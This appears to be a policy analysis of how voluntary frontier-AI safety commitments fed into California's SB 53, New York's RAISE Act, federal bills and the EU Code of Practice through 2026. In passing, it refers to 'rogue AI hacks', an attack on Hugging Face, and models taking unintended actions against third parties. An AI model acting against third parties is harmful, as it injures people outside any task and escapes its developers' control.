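The call has no deadlines or common limits on risk, so it is vaguer than the Seoul commitments, which at least set a date for publishing a framework and specified when companies should stop. The promise to share alerts is the most useful part, because neither the state laws nor the EU Code requires developers to alert each other.

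### The US government and the state laws

The Trump administration first tried to stop the states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over these laws and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. States on that list risked losing some federal broadband money. SB 53 still took effect three weeks later, because a president cannot repeal a state law by order. In March 2026 the administration asked Congress to displace state laws it considered cumbersome, according to CSIS.

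Anthropic's announcement of its Mythos model in April changed the debate. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, describes a "remarkable shift" among officials who had dismissed the national security risks of AI. Congressional proposals then began to combine federal safety duties with preemption:

- In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would have displaced state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. Bullock called it the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought its preemption would make it harmful overall.
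- In July they introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. Policy Gradients notes that it would have taken precedence over new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, while generally leaving states free to regulate how people use AI.
- In September a Senate draft combined a duty of care for AI companies, a federal power to block unsafe models, and preemption of state laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

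Opponents of preemption feared that Congress would replace working state laws with something weaker. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others in a letter to Senate leaders that September (ARI, 2026). They asked for binding standards, mandatory independent audits and a federal minimum that states could exceed.

#### The three proposals of December 2026

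By early December, the main proposals had moved toward that position. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

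| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models? | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| What must a model satisfy? | No binding federal safety standards | The government must approve it before release | Government safety standards, for internal use as well as release |
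| Can the government limit the pace of development? | No | No | Yes, including by requiring human oversight |
| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

All three would legally require outside evaluation, which American developers now accept by agreement. They would also give the government at least part of the power to halt a model, a power the state laws left out.

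The FRONTIER Act relies most on practices that companies already follow. The duties in the July version include model cards, risk frameworks, independent audits and incident reports (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The July text also uses the states' threshold for catastrophic risk (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

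The MONITOR Act would have the government license advanced models. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the administration already does. The administration does already press developers to submit their models, but Trump's June 2026 order expressly ruled out using its provisions to create a licensing requirement.

The SAFE AI Act, the American proposal that goes furthest, would mandate safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Rep. Sara Jacobs calls it "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, such as the attack on Hugging Face. CAISI could also require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. This is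 the closest any American proposal comes to a legal version of the Seoul promise to stop, and it would let officials set the limit instead of the company.

The SAFE AI Act is also the only one of the three bills with a Republican backer, and it has just one. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost at once. Unpassed bills lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce them in the next Congress, which Democrats will control.

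### Why these practices stayed voluntary

Cost explains well why no law requires companies to stop development. A company that halts alone loses customers and staff to rivals that carry on, which is why Anthropic withdrew its own pledge. Cost explains much less well why no law requires companies to be able to shut down their models, because a company that runs its models on its own servers already has most of what it needs to do so, and SB 1047 did not require more of companies that released their weights.

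Antitrust law, the main legal obstacle, affects only part of the sharing that companies promised. It makes talks about pace and release dates risky, but legislators could require warnings about attacks or security flaws without much difficulty.

Immature safety methods are a stronger reason for caution about rules that halt development. Britain's AI Security Institute told Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). If nobody can measure a risk well, a law that stops development at a fixed level of risk will stop some safe models and miss some dangerous ones. The same uncertainty supports giving officials emergency powers, because they may have to act on an incident without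 waiting for a good test.

The differences between countries come mostly from political choices. The EU and California faced the same costs and immature tests as Britain, Japan and Canada, but still required companies to write frameworks and report incidents. In Washington, the president opposed binding rules and Congress could not agree on preemption, while state legislators passed laws covering the same companies.

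## What predicted which practices became law

Legislators left out much of what companies had pledged and added a few duties that no company had pledged. Seven explanations could account for their choices:

- Prior adoption: practices that most companies already followed should have become law, and rare ones should not.
- Low cost: legislators should have chosen duties that companies could meet with existing staff and documents.
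- Ease of checking: the laws should cover things an outsider can observe, such as a published document or a mark in an image file.
- A legal model in another field: lawmakers should have copied rules that already worked for aircraft or banks.
- Company support: duties that leading developers endorsed should have passed, and those they fought should have failed.
- A triggering incident: laws should have followed accidents or scandals.
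- Shared drafters: where the same people advised several governments, the laws should resemble each other.

### Two theories of voluntary rules

Economists who study pollution have a reason to doubt the first explanation. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) argues that companies restrain themselves in order to prevent laws. Suppose a law would be worth $15 million to the public, and campaigning for it would cost $10 million in time and money. The campaign is worth running. But if companies voluntarily provide protections worth $6 million, the law would add only $9 million, which is less than the campaign would cost, so the public doesn't campaign. The companies have avoided the law by providing protections worth less than half of what it would have required. The economists also found that companies cut their releases of toxic chemicals when the threat of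 regulation, measured by membership of conservation groups, grew.

*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports experiments in which modest voluntary environmental programmes made voters, activists and government officials less keen on strict regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry joined.

On this theory, the pledges of 2023 and 2024 should have protected AI companies from legislation, but they didn't in California. The experiments suggest that patchy participation was one reason. According to SB 53's findings, some developers reported less than others. A second attempt at legislation was also easier because supporters of SB 1047 had already organised and got a bill through the legislature by 2024. The theory fits federal policy better, as the White House offered its Accord while the president opposed a binding law.

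The other theory is that pledges are a stage on the way to law. It often draws on Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, who define hard law as precise, legally binding obligations that a third party has authority to apply. Soft law is weaker on one or more of these points. Abbott and Snidal argue that governments, companies and activists often prefer soft law because it is easier to agree on, copes better with uncertainty and allows compromise between parties with different interests. These are good reasons for soft law to come first, but they don't imply that hard law will follow, since parties who like the soft version may keep it.

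Peter Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* (February 2025) describes the stages by which voluntary AI safety practices could become law. Individual company policies grow into joint pledges with governments, and the workable parts become industry best practice. Legislators then codify that practice, perhaps with added requirements, if too few companies follow it or it proves inadequate. Wildeford compared this with aviation, where airlines' voluntary standards became the foundation for federal rules, but he doubted that AI would allow decades for the process, as aviation had.

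The sequence took two years, from Anthropic's first policy in September 2023 to SB 53 in September 2025. The states mostly required less than companies had volunteered, which is not quite what Wildeford described. In Abbott and Snidal's terms, California made the Seoul promise harder by making it binding and giving it an enforcer, but softer by dropping the rule about when to stop.

### How far companies had adopted the practices

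The best evidence on prior adoption is Wang and colleagues' study of the White House commitments. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the pledge's wording and applied them to all sixteen signatories. For each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator, two researchers independently looked for evidence in the company's own publications up to the end of 2024. They agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team settled the rest. The cut-off is useful because it falls before all three state frontier laws, although after the EU adopted the AI Act.

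The table adds an average for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, the three signatories that METR treats as covered by the state laws.

| Commitment | Average, all sixteen | Average, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | Legal duty that followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarks and provenance | 92% | 100% | Labelling laws in the EU, California and elsewhere |
| Public reporting | 64% | 86% | Transparency reports; EU documentation |
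| Research on societal risks | 55% | 75% | None |
| Information sharing | 53% | 92% | Incident reports to officials; none between companies |
| Society's greatest challenges | 35% | 44% | None |
| Red teaming | 35% | 89% | Testing in the EU; the company's own framework in the states |
| Bounties for outside reports of flaws | 34% | 83% | None |
| Security of model weights | 17% | 56% | Adequate protection in the EU; the company's own description in the states |

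The study's abstract gives 17% for weight security, while its detailed results give 22.9%. The difference is entirely due to Palantir, which scores zero in the first figure and full marks in the second. Weight security ranks last either way, yet it became law in the EU and all three states.

Prior adoption barely predicted which commitments led to some legal duty. The five that did averaged 52%, and the other three averaged 41%. Most of that gap comes from watermarking, where half the companies got full marks only because they made no audio or image models. The other half still averaged 84%. Without watermarking, the averages are 42% and 41%.

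Adoption by the leaders alone doesn't explain which practices became law either. The three leading companies scored 83% on bounties, which no state frontier law requires, but only 56% on weight security.

The study shows that legislators did not need public evidence of a practice before they wrote it into law. Weight security may not have been rare, though, because the study counts only what companies published.

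The vaguest commitments also produced no legal duties. Wang and colleagues found "protecting children" and "advancing privacy" exceptionally hard to score because the pledge did not specify what would count as meeting them. A legislator would have the same trouble turning them into an offence. A practice apparently has to be definite enough to describe in a statute, which is a much weaker condition than being easy to check.

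### Two California bills, a year apart

SB 1047 and SB 53 are the closest thing to an experiment on this subject because they had the same author, Senator Scott Wiener, and went to the same governor twelve months apart.

SB 1047 reached Newsom despite what Gluck (2024) called staunch resistance from many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI (*California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*). The bill would have required developers to submit their safety plans to the Attorney General, who could have held them liable if models under their control caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024).

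Newsom (2024) wrote in *SB 1047 Veto Message* that "safety protocols must be adopted", and he accepted that California might have to act alone. But he objected that the bill chose which models to regulate by their size. He argued that a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous, while a large one would face strict rules even when doing basic tasks. He also wanted a law based on evidence about how AI capabilities were developing.

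Newsom's stated reason for vetoing SB 1047 was that it left out small, dangerous models. SB 53's compute and revenue thresholds leave them out too, so if that reason had been decisive, we would expect him to have vetoed SB 53 as well.

#### The report in between

Governor Newsom got the evidence he had asked for. His office announced the final version of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on 17 June 2025, nine months after he convened the group that wrote it (Office of the Governor of California, 2025). Fei-Fei Li, a prominent critic of SB 1047, was one of the group's three leaders.

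The group found that evidence of danger had grown since the veto. OpenAI had rated its models as medium risk for weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy, and its o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists. Google had reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro passed an early warning threshold for help with cyberattacks.

The group endorsed no bill, but it gave legislators arguments for disclosure. It argued that companies already produced most of the information for their own use, so publishing it would add little burden. It also thought AI companies were so far from good practice that they could reveal more without giving up much security or commercial advantage. The first argument suggests that prior adoption did matter in one way. A company that already writes a safety framework can publish it with little extra work, so adoption makes a disclosure law easier to comply with, even if it doesn't decide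 which practices legislators choose.

Three weeks later, Senator Scott Wiener announced amendments based on the group's work. SB 53 had previously covered whistleblowers and CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster for startups and researchers. The amendments added requirements for frameworks and incident reports.

Some of SB 53's limits also came from the experts. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommended starting with a narrow, tightly defined set of reportable harms, because broad criteria in other fields had overwhelmed officials with trivial reports. Industry pressure therefore need not explain SB 53's narrow definition of an incident. But the report also recommended regular reviews and suggested letting agencies widen the criteria. California's emergency office has no power to do so, so the narrow definition will remain unless the legislature changes it.

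SB 53 omits other recommendations from the group entirely. It does not require companies to publish the details of outside testing that the group wanted disclosed. It also gives no legal safe harbour to independent researchers, whom companies' terms of service often forbid from testing models for safety flaws.

#### Which duties survived

The table also includes New York's RAISE Act before and after its amendment, because that law offers a second comparison.

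| Duty | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) | RAISE Act (June 2025) | RAISE Act (March 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger; fewer events |
| Security of weights | Reasonable protections | Company describes its own | Reasonable protections | Company describes its own |
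| Whistleblower protection | Yes, including contractors | Yes, mainly for safety staff | No | No |
| Ban on releasing models with unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Outside audit | Yes | No | Probably not | No |
| Ability to shut models down | Yes | No | No | No |
| Duties for computing clusters | Yes | No | No | No |

SB 53 kept four of SB 1047's eight duties, three of them in weaker form. Newsom had not cited any of the four dropped duties as a reason for vetoing SB 1047. The lighter duties therefore explain why he signed SB 53 better than his veto message does, but the evidence of risk had also grown by then. Trump had revoked Biden's executive order, and the federal AI Safety Institute, whose work on safety guidance Newsom had praised in his veto message, had a new name and different priorities. Comparing two bills can't show which of these changes mattered most.

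New York allows a cleaner comparison in one respect, because the same act can be compared before and after its amendment. Governor Hochul insisted on the amendment after California had enacted SB 53. The amendment weakened the act overall, but it also added public transparency reports, loss of control as a category of catastrophic risk, and an office that can make rules. Pressure to lighten the bill would not have produced those additions on its own. CSIS suggests a "lock-in effect," in which other states moved quickly toward California's text once California had settled on one that industry could tolerate.

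The legislatures of both states voted to ban the release of unreasonably dangerous models, and both governors stopped the bans. This suggests an explanation missing from the list of seven, that governors would accept a duty only if companies could still decide whether to release a model. No state frontier law takes that decision away from companies, including the one in Illinois, whose auditor can criticise a company but cannot block a release. CSIS points out that when Anthropic restricted its Mythos model in April 2026, no authority could have compelled it to. In the EU, by contrast, the Commission can order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model.

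### Practices against predictors

The next table applies the first six explanations to twelve practices. "Adopted first" refers to what leading companies were doing before the first relevant law. The last two columns use the five-step scale, where step 2 is a pledge, step 3 is a duty to disclose, step 4 is a duty to act, and step 5 is a duty that an outsider verifies.

| Practice | Adopted first? | Cheap? | Easy to check? | Legal model elsewhere? | Leading companies in favour? | Triggering incident? | US states | EU |
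|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | 4; 5 in Illinois from 2028 | 2 |
| Transparency reports | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 4 | 4 |
| Incident reports | No | Yes | No | Yes | Mixed | No | 4 | 4 |
| Content labels | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mixed | Yes | 4 in California | 4 |
| Whistleblower protection | No | Yes | No | Yes | Mixed | Yes | 4 | 4 |
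| Weight security | Unclear | Partly | No | Yes | Mixed | No | 3 | 4 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Mixed | No | 3 | 4 |
| Outside evaluation | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Mixed | No | 3 | 2 |
| Outside audit | No | No | Yes | Yes | Mixed | No | 4 in Illinois from 2028 | 1 |
| Shutdown ability | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Only after the laws | 1 | 1 |
| Halting dangerous work | Pledge only | No | No | Yes | No | Only after the laws | 2 | 2 |
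| Warning rivals | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Mixed | No | 2 | 2 |

Low cost fits the American laws best. Every practice that reached step 4 in California was cheap, and none of the four expensive ones did. But some cheap practices also fell short. A shutdown duty would have cost little for companies that run their own models, and warnings to rivals would cost even less. Cost also doesn't explain EU law, which requires testing even though it is expensive.

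Company support looks like almost as good a predictor. Legislators enacted the two practices that leading developers clearly favoured, and neither of the two that they clearly resisted. But most practices divided the industry, so company support can't predict which of those became law. Support can also be a result of a law's contents as well as a cause. Anthropic, for example, endorsed SB 53 three days after legislators had scaled it back. And laws can eventually pass despite industry opposition. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that Volvo introduced the modern seat belt in 1959 and that the US government made seat belts compulsory in new cars in 1968, over the car industry's objections.

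Neither prior adoption nor ease of checking reliably predicted which practices became law. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection became law in several places, although companies had done little of either and outsiders can seldom tell whether a company is complying. Content labels, which anyone with a detector can test, became law, but California's audit requirement did not, even though it was easy to check.

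Nearly every practice has a model somewhere in existing law. Regulators license drugs before sale, accountants audit companies, and a 2015 law protects companies that share warnings about cyberattacks. Because such models are so common, they can't explain why some practices became law and others didn't, but they do help explain the form of the rules, such as the burden of proof in California's whistleblower provisions.

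Incidents mattered for labelling, where legislators could cite fake calls, and for whistleblower protections, where they could cite OpenAI's exit agreements. California passed SB 53 without such an incident. The attack on Hugging Face has prompted bills, a lawsuit and a federal guidance document, but no new statute as of early December 2026.

The table has no column for shared drafters because the same experts and companies discussed all twelve practices. Having drafters in common can explain why laws in different places look alike, but not why legislators chose frameworks over shutdown switches.

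Twelve cases are too few to rank these causes. Six yes-or-no predictors allow 64 combinations, and twelve practices can cover at most twelve of them. The state laws are also not independent, since New York and Illinois copied much of California's text. Whoever codes the predictors already knows how each case ended, which could bias the coding. The codes for cost are especially open to argument. A company has to detect an incident before it can report one, and detection takes expensive monitoring. If that monitoring counts as a cost of incident reporting, it is no longer true that only cheap duties reached step 4 in California.

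The cases can refute sweeping claims, because one clear exception is enough. Legislators sometimes codify practices that companies do not already follow, and they sometimes act before a disaster.

### Shared experts or industry pressure

CSIS attributes the similarity of the laws to coevolution rather than to Europe exporting its rules to America. The same small group of experts, campaigners and companies worked on all the texts between late 2023 and 2025. Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU Code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford vice-chaired another of the Code's working groups and was a lead writer of the California Report. He also co-wrote the study of the White House commitments, so the evidence on compliance came from the same group. Some of the campaign groups active in both Europe and America shared philanthropic funders.

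Critics of SB 53 say the law was weaker because the technology industry had lobbied against it, according to Winshell (2025), *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. Eight of California's members of Congress had urged Newsom to veto its predecessor, SB 1047, according to Pho (2026), *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

The two accounts mostly explain different things. Coevolution explains which subjects the drafters considered. Frameworks, incident reports and weight security recur because the same people brought them from one text to the next. But the shutdown duty was largely a Californian idea. European legislators never considered it, and experts told CSIS that even strong supporters of AI safety in Europe would have found SB 1047 too burdensome at the time.

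Coevolution does not explain why legislators removed duties from drafts when experts still wanted them. Less than three months after the California working group recommended outside assessment, legislators dropped the audit requirement from SB 53 to meet opponents' concerns. CSIS itself attributes the removal of the ban on releasing high-risk models partly to industry opposition.

Still, the trade groups that opposed SB 53 lost. They would have preferred no bill, or a much weaker one. The law requires summaries of risks from internal use, which companies had not been publishing. Illinois then adopted the audit requirement that California had dropped, and OpenAI and Anthropic approved of it. Illinois moved faster than California, which gave opponents less time to attack the bill.

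## Whether early adopters gained from codification

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety frameworks between September 2023 and May 2024, more than a year before any law required one. Moving first could have reduced their work when the laws arrived, given them more influence over the text, earned them better legal treatment, or given them an advantage over rivals who found the new rules harder to meet. The evidence suggests that they saved some work, had some influence and gained small legal benefits, but that the rules burden the leading companies more than those behind them.

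No study appears to have measured these gains in money or market share. The early adopters are also among the largest and richest developers, so it would be hard to separate the effect of moving first from the effect of size. Share prices would not help much, because OpenAI and Anthropic were privately held when Governor Newsom signed SB 53.

### Compliance costs

A company that already had a framework should have had less to write. CSIS cites a 2025 report by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative that compared several companies' published frameworks with the safety and security measures in the EU Code of Practice and found a great deal of alignment. In July 2026, OpenAI set out how its own existing work lined up with the Code, as Daws (2026) reports in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*.

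Some of this overlap was by design, since the Code's drafters could draw on the companies' own documents. The overlap in topics also does not show how much work companies saved. A company that already tested for biological risks still had to write a model report for the AI Office justifying its decision to release. Anthropic and OpenAI both had to draft separate frameworks for regulators despite their older policies.

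The available estimates suggest that the paperwork cost little. When the US Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports on frontier models in 2024, it expected them to take about 5,200 hours a year across no more than 15 companies. For 15 companies, that is roughly 350 hours each, or nine weeks of one person's time. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, asked several language models to estimate the cost of complying with an early version of New York's RAISE Act. Their answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year. At $300 an hour, the highest figure comes to $843,000, or about 0.17% of the $500 million in revenue that makes a developer "large".

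Both figures are rough, and neither is an estimate for a law now in force. They also leave out most of the cost of the tests, which can involve weeks of work by paid experts. But the state laws let each company choose its tests, so a late adopter could comply without matching what Anthropic spends on uplift trials. Early adopters therefore saved part of a small cost. The saving may be larger in Europe, where signatories of the Code normally have to bring in outside evaluators.

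### Anthropic's proposal and the text of SB 53

Anthropic published its proposal for a transparency law on 7 July 2025. The table compares it with SB 53.

| | Anthropic's proposal (July 2025) | SB 53 as signed (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | The largest developers, with suggested cut-offs of about $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in annual research or capital spending | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue |
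| Safety framework | Public; the company writes its own | Public; the company writes its own on ten set topics and must follow it |
| Report on each model | A system card summarising tests, results and safeguards | A transparency report, which may be part of a system card |
| False statements | Unlawful to lie about compliance with the framework | Unlawful, and also for statements about catastrophic risk |
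| Security of model weights | Not included | The company describes its own |
| Incident reports | Not included | Within 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger |
| Penalties | Civil penalties, after 30 days to fix the violation | Up to $1 million per violation, with no period to fix it |

Anthropic's proposal and the law both include the framework, the model report and the ban on false statements, which make up a large part of the law. But Senator Wiener announced his own version of these duties within days of Anthropic's proposal, and the working group Newsom appointed had recommended more transparency in June, so the two texts may have had the same sources.

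Anthropic is more likely to have directly influenced the revenue threshold. Wiener's July text defined large developers by computing power alone, and legislators added the $500 million threshold in September, two months after Anthropic had suggested using revenue. But their threshold was five times higher than Anthropic's, so it exempted more of the company's smaller competitors. They also added duties that Anthropic had left out of its proposal.

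Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025. It would have preferred a federal law but thought the technology would advance before one passed. It argued that the bill would require what it and other leading developers already did, and that without such a law companies would be tempted to cut back their safety work to compete. It also asked for more detail about tests and for rules that could change with the technology. Legislators had already finished amending the bill, so the endorsement may have helped it pass but did not alter it.

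Companies probably had more influence through the documents they had already written. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that the AI Office has to enforce rules whose key terms partly depend on the providers' own criteria. Developers decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, and no rule requires them to disclose that these are choices. In an open letter summarised in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), European campaign groups complain that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check. The companies that wrote the first frameworks had the most say in these terms, but later entrants can also set their own criteria, so the early adopters gain little advantage over them.

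### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when rules come to serve the companies they are supposed to control. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation and shape it to their benefit, for example by keeping out new competitors.

In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a rush of state regulation that he said was hurting startups. He was responding to an essay in which Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, described his fear of AI. The next month, after Anthropic reported that hackers had used its model in a spying campaign, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that supporters of regulation were using dubious studies to scare people into regulating open models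 out of existence.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied a week after Sacks's post. He pointed out that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue from most of its duties. He argued that Anthropic had no reason to harm startups because they are among its most important customers, and repeated that the company preferred a single federal standard.

Amodei has the stronger argument on SB 53. A startup that trains no frontier model has no obligations under the law's frontier provisions, and one that does must publish a short report and submit incident reports. LeCun's worry also does not fit the statute, which lets developers release their weights. Sacks had a stronger case about the combined effect of many state AI bills, some of which do apply to small companies. But Anthropic did not write most of those bills, and state legislators had been drafting frontier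 bills well before its proposal.

A more plausible kind of capture is that large developers as a group may have gained from laws that require them to describe their own practices, because such laws can relieve the pressure for stricter ones. Bans on releasing dangerous models failed in both California and New York, while disclosure requirements passed. But any such gain would go to OpenAI, which opposed SB 53 before asking for a stronger version in 2026, as much as to Anthropic.

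The companies have also tried to influence elections. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Leading the Future, a rival group that opposes strict state rules, had started in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Any early adopters trying to buy favourable regulation therefore faced well-funded opposition.

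### What signing the EU Code brings

The Code offers the clearest legal reward for adopting a practice before a law spells it out. Signatories can rely on it to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the Code, the Commission then focuses on whether they follow it, and they benefit from "increased trust". If they did not carry out every commitment immediately after signing, the AI Office would treat them as acting in good faith. They also sit on a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply the Code, according to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

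A provider that declines to sign the Code must report its own measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the Code in a gap analysis. The Commission warns that such a provider may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about what the provider does.

Signing a code of practice may also reduce a fine. Article 101 of the AI Act requires the Commission to take commitments made in these codes into account when it sets the amount. The article does not specify how much to reduce the fine, and the Commission has not yet fined anyone under these rules, so the size of any reduction is unknown.

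As of September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Cohere and Aleph Alpha, along with smaller, mostly European firms. No Chinese developer is on the list. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act".

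Signing brings no comparable benefit in California. In August 2025 OpenAI asked Governor Newsom to treat developers as complying with the state's rules if they had signed the EU Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. SB 53 accepts only federal substitutes, and only for its incident reporting rules.

### Whether refusing has cost Meta anything

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak (2026) reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the requests as a preliminary step that may lead to a formal investigation.

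The Commission did not name the developers that received its questions on safety and security. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, told Euractiv that only some of the most advanced developers had received them, because the Commission had already been in close contact with others for months. This looks like the extra trust that signatories were promised, but Virkkunen did not say that signing made the difference. Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral did not immediately tell Euractiv whether they had heard from the Commission.

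The two developers under the most visible pressure since then have both been signatories. According to Uuk, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November for more detail on their safety incidents, including how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. By 6 December it was assessing their answers. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month.

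Meta has faced no publicly known enforcement step, although Borak lists its models among those involved in the hacking incidents that preceded the August requests. It has kept releasing models, including Muse Spark 1.3 in September and Muse Wonder in October. Some consequences of refusing to sign would not be public, since gap analyses and requests for information are confidential. The public evidence suggests that an incident draws far more regulatory attention than a missing signature does, and that having signed offers little protection after an incident.

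Meta also could not escape the heavier duties by publishing its weights. Constantin's *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) explains that the exemption for open models does not apply to those with systemic risk, and that Muse Wonder is very likely one of them. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers in the EU, reads the August requests as showing that the AI Office expects companies either to have signed the Code or to have met its three chapters in another way. On that reading, Meta still had to meet the Code's standard despite not signing it.

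### State laws that reward following a standard

Some American states reward companies for following general standards on AI risk. The best known are the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that NIST published in 2023, and ISO 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI systems. Fryc, in *Incentives or Obligations*, compares the laws that refer to them:

- **Texas** gives developers and users of AI systems a defence if they follow NIST's framework or a similar one.
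- **Colorado's** 2024 AI Act required organisations that use high-risk systems to have a risk programme in line with such a framework, and offered a defence for complying. A state working group then proposed dropping the references to outside standards, and legislators repealed the defence in 2026, before it had taken effect.
- **California and New York** require large frontier developers to publish how they use national and international standards, but promise nothing in return.
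- **Montana** requires organisations that use AI in critical infrastructure to take such standards into account.

The Texas defence protects a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review while substantially following the framework. The same section also protects a company that finds the violation through red teaming, which directly rewards a practice that began voluntarily. But the Texas law mostly forbids deliberate misuse, such as building a system to encourage self-harm, so the defence is of little use to a developer worried about catastrophic risk.

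These rewards are uncertain. In Colorado, a company that built a NIST programme in 2024 to qualify for the defence would have lost that option two years later, when the defence no longer existed. Bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont would protect developers from some product liability suits if they test their systems and file a data sheet with the state, but companies can't rely on that protection unless the bills pass.

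Standards can matter in court even where no AI statute mentions them. Fryc notes that judges often accept industry standards as evidence of reasonable care, and that following them can help a company avoid punitive damages. The precedents Fryc cites on this point involve older industries, including a cruise line and carmakers, so applying them to AI is a prediction, though a sensible one. Courts have still punished manufacturers that met the industry standard but knew of a remaining danger and failed to fix it or warn people. An AI developer could be in the same position if its own tests had found such a danger and it did neither.

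### Thresholds and rivals

The American thresholds are high, whereas leading companies that wanted rules to hold back smaller competitors would have wanted low ones. CSIS cites the research group Epoch AI, which in May 2026 tracked only three models trained with more than 10^26 operations: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Companies often don't disclose their training compute, and METR treats Google and Anthropic as covered too, but by either count the state laws apply to a handful of leading companies.

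A rival with $400 million in revenue can train an equally powerful model without publishing a framework, summarising its risk assessments or facing the state laws' fines. This gives the rival a small advantage, since the paperwork costs little. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required the Attorney General to tell the legislature if smaller developers were creating substantial catastrophic risk and to propose a response, but legislators dropped that provision.

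Europe's rules apply at a lower compute threshold. Epoch counted about fifteen models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, and the AI Act presumes that all of them carry systemic risk. A smaller European developer could find the evaluation and security duties much harder to afford than Google does. This is the best argument that codification disadvantages followers, but the disadvantage comes from the EU's lower threshold, which early adopters did not need to ask for.

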